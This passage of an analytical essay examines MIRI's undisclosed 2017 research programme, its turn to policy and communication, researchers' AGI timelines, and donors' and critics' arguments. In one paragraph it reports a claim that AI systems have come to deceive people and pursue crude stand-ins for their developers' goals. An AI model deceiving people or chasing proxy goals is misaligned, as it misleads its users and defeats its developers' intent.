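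Sabien's opinion of the private research is similar to this reading but kinder. He called one research push "absolutely the right bet" but said it had produced essentially nothing. It was an ambitious project involving many people and based on a speculative idea that might have been amazing. He dated it to 2020 and 2021, when the 2017 programme was ending, so he may have had the years slightly wrong or meant a later attempt.

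He also thought MIRI's private estimates of a project's chance of success were fairly accurate. If so, its estimate for the 2017 programme would be very useful to outsiders. Failure would not be surprising if MIRI had given the programme a 10% chance, but it would need explaining if MIRI had given it 70%. MIRI has apparently never published an estimate for it.

If the turn to policy reflected MIRI's judgement of its own research, it adds almost nothing to what MIRI had already admitted in 2020. Both reflect the same two men losing hope in the same work. So if the 2017 programme counts as one failure of research without publication pressure, the turn to policy doesn't count as a second.

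### A verdict on the field

At the end of 2024, MIRI explained its turn to policy and communication by writing that alignment research "both at MIRI and in the larger field" had gone "far too slowly to prevent disaster". The larger field includes people who published all their work. If MIRI judged open and closed research equally hopeless, its decision to leave research is very weak evidence about whether publishing helps.

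According to Bourgon, Soares and Yudkowsky go further and think that humanity shouldn't be attempting technical alignment at its present level of intelligence. They would rather people found ways to enhance human minds and left the problem to the smarter people who result. If this was already true in 2017, the programme would have failed under any publication policy.

How to judge the research depends on how much time is left before AGI. The employee who wrote about hiring in 2022 understood Soares and Yudkowsky to think that MIRI's research was producing results, but too slowly. In the autumn of 2023, MIRI polled most of its researchers on when AGI would arrive, and the median answer was nine years. The mean was 14.6 years, partly because one person said 52.

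Nine years from 2023 is 2032, within the 2030 to 2040 range that people at MIRI had given in 2016 and 2017. The comparison is rough because the people and the definitions of AGI were not all the same, but it suggests that the expected date had not moved much and that MIRI had used up about six of the years it thought it had. Its leaders still think the time is short. MIRI's *The Problem* (2024) wouldn't rule out AI more capable than any human within a year or two. Gioino (2026), in *Ex–Google engineer Nate Soares hasn’t added to his 401(k) in a decade*, reported that Soares thinks humanity more likely than not has less than ten years left.

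If the deadline drove the decision, MIRI ended the trial early. Suppose a team free from publication pressure had a 50% chance of solving the problem within 15 years, and the same chance of success in each year it kept trying. The probability that it would still have no solution after four years is 0.5^(4/15), or about 83%. Foundational work probably starts slowly, which would make the figure higher. So even a research programme with good prospects would usually look like a failure when Soares and Yudkowsky moved on.

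They also turned out to have more time than they used. Nearly six years have passed since December 2020 without the catastrophe they feared, so a programme that began in 2017 could by now have run for nine and a half years. Nobody knows what it would have produced in that time. This doesn't prove that they were wrong to stop, since they could not have known how long they had, and they had lost hope in the work as well as patience with it.

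A reader of the June 2024 newsletter asked why, if the point of pausing AI is to use the extra time, MIRI would not want to fund research on the problems it thinks humanity has to solve. MIRI does still support a little of this research. A researcher who returned to full-time alignment work in January 2026, and has since left the institute, explained that MIRI doesn't want to halt AI forever and so will eventually need a technical solution. MIRI would presumably answer the reader that securing the extra time has to come first. That is reasonable for an institute with a few dozen people at most, but it can't justify giving up on foundational research altogether, because such research takes years and a pause may not last.

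### A public willing to listen

MIRI might also have turned to policy because policy had started to look possible. Until then, MIRI had put more hope in a technical solution because the obstacles to an international halt seemed greater. Stewart wrote that MIRI had become "increasingly pessimistic" about solving alignment in time and "more hopeful (relatively speaking)" about agreements between governments.

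Several things in 2023 surprised MIRI's staff. People who knew nothing about the subject reacted sensibly to Yudkowsky's interviews. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. At a closed-door US Senate forum that Bourgon attended in December, the majority leader began by asking everyone for their probability of doom. GPT-4, released by OpenAI that spring, was also better than some at MIRI had expected, which made the matter seem more urgent.

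This explains MIRI's choice of policy and communication much better than its decision to leave research, since the cuts had begun two years earlier. But it also makes the turn weaker evidence about the quality of the research. An institute should switch when something better comes along, so if the chance to influence governments had suddenly improved, MIRI could have had good reason to leave research that was still worth doing.

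The new work provides a kind of feedback that the 2017 programme lacked. MIRI can count book sales and viewers. Audience members at Soares's Harvard talk on AI and extinction answered surveys before and after he spoke, and the institute planned to hire someone to find out which arguments work. MIRI didn't give this feedback as a reason for the change. Still, its leaders, like Thomas Kwa after his year on Soares's team, moved to work with more visible results, though no journal or hiring committee had pushed them to.

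Outsiders can now criticise MIRI's output as soon as it appears. rcc (2026), in *rcc's Shortform*, objected that the new video advertisement never defines superintelligence or explains why it would threaten anybody. On this view, the video makes viewers feel that extinction is bad, which they already believed, without linking extinction to AI. Another reader thought the advertisement was fine because plenty of people already distrust AI companies. MIRI can test who is right and change the video, but outsiders had no way to criticise the 2017 programme like this.

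When MIRI announced its new priorities, most commenters on a forum for effective altruists were pleased, and several praised its humility. One thought the turn was probably a mistake, because MIRI would gain little political influence but would put people off technical research. That danger is real, since a young researcher may reasonably hesitate to enter a field that one of its oldest institutes has given up on. By late 2026 the prediction about political influence looked too pessimistic. MIRI could point to calls for a possible slowdown from heads of AI companies and more than a thousand employees, though other people and several incidents with AI systems also contributed to those calls.

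Disappointment with its own research best explains why MIRI cut back in 2020 and 2021. The deadline and the new audience together explain why it took up policy in 2023 instead of trying another line of research, and Bourgon gave both of these reasons himself. Only the cutback bears on the test, and MIRI had already disclosed it publicly.

### The research record as an argument about policy

Since MIRI turned to policy and communication, people have argued over whether its past as a research institute should make its warnings more believable or less. MIRI wants the major powers to shut down the development of the most advanced AI worldwide, so the question matters even to people with no interest in how alignment researchers publish.

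MIRI uses its research history as a credential. On the page where it asks people to contact their representatives, MIRI mentions that it has been researching advanced AI for over two decades.

Others use the record against MIRI. The would-be donor who raised the secrecy in 2025 wanted a list of MIRI's outputs and costs for the last several years. The donor granted that withholding research might be reasonable when asking a few large donors for money, but thought it a poor way to raise money from the public. Sabien replied that MIRI suits donors willing to back unusual experiments. The donor then asked which past projects had succeeded, which failures had been justifiable, and what they showed about the team's competence. Sabien named the agent foundations work and the book as successes. He couldn't offer much guidance about the future, because MIRI intended to try things unlike anything it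 had done before and its people had changed so much.

The donor's questions were fair, and Sabien's answer was honest. But if the new projects are too different for the old failure to count against them, the old successes aren't evidence in their favor either.

A second commenter attacked MIRI's judgement about AI itself, quoting Clara Collier's review of the book in *Asterisk* magazine. Collier observed that in 2008 Yudkowsky was describing hand-coded systems and thought little of neural networks, and that he and Soares still reach the same conclusions even though AI has developed in a completely different way. The commenter added that Yudkowsky still favoured symbolic AI, which works with explicit rules, in about 2015. Another reader found a 2008 post in which Yudkowsky dismissed the traditional form of symbolic AI. The commenter later marked some of his own recollections as unreliable,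 but Collier's point doesn't depend on them.

Sabien replied that MIRI's argument had never depended on the type of AI. The argument is that any system powerful enough to do what people want from it will be very hard to make safe. He compared the forecast to predicting that Stockfish, a chess program far stronger than any human, will beat a human opponent, which anyone can do without knowing what moves it will make.

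In a discussion of *MIRI 2024 Communications Strategy*, a reader had already answered an argument of this kind with a comparison to climate science. A climate forecast for 2100 almost always has implications for 2040 and 2070, even though it doesn't require predicting tomorrow's weather. A theory about where AI will end up should likewise make some predictions about the years in between. This comparison is better than the one to Stockfish, because people are confident about Stockfish after seeing it win a huge number of games, and there is no such record for superintelligence. Sabien did claim some successful predictions, including that AI systems would deceive people and pursue crude stand-ins for the goals their developers intended. Those predictions deserve more weight in judging the theory than either the 2017 programme or the old opinions about neural networks.

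The failed research has only a limited bearing on MIRI's policy message. The case for a halt depends on alignment being very difficult, dangerous AI being fairly near, and governments being able to stop it. The failure of the 2017 programme is slight evidence that alignment is very difficult, because an able group tried for years and made almost no progress, but the group would also have failed if the problem was manageable and its approach was wrong. The failure has no clear bearing on how soon dangerous AI will arrive, and none on whether a treaty could work. Inventing alternatives to gradient descent also takes quite different skills from drafting international agreements, so critics can't infer much about the governance team from the engineers' lack of success.

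Donors seem to have separated the two as well. Of the roughly 350 people who gave to the 2025 fundraiser, 155 had given before, and they provided 62% of the money. Good Ventures, which Moskovitz co-founded, paid for many of Open Philanthropy's grants. MIRI's *Top Contributors* lists Open Philanthropy as its largest supporter, with $15.9 million in total. Nobody knows how many former donors stayed away, but many who had funded the failed research were evidently willing to fund a campaign.

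The secrecy weakens MIRI's message to governments that its own research went too slowly, because that message relies partly on work nobody outside MIRI can examine. The rest of its case is public, and the book's argument that companies grow AI systems without understanding them doesn't depend on the 2017 programme. But a technical account of what MIRI's engineers tried and where they got stuck would be better evidence that the problem is hard than the bare report that they failed.
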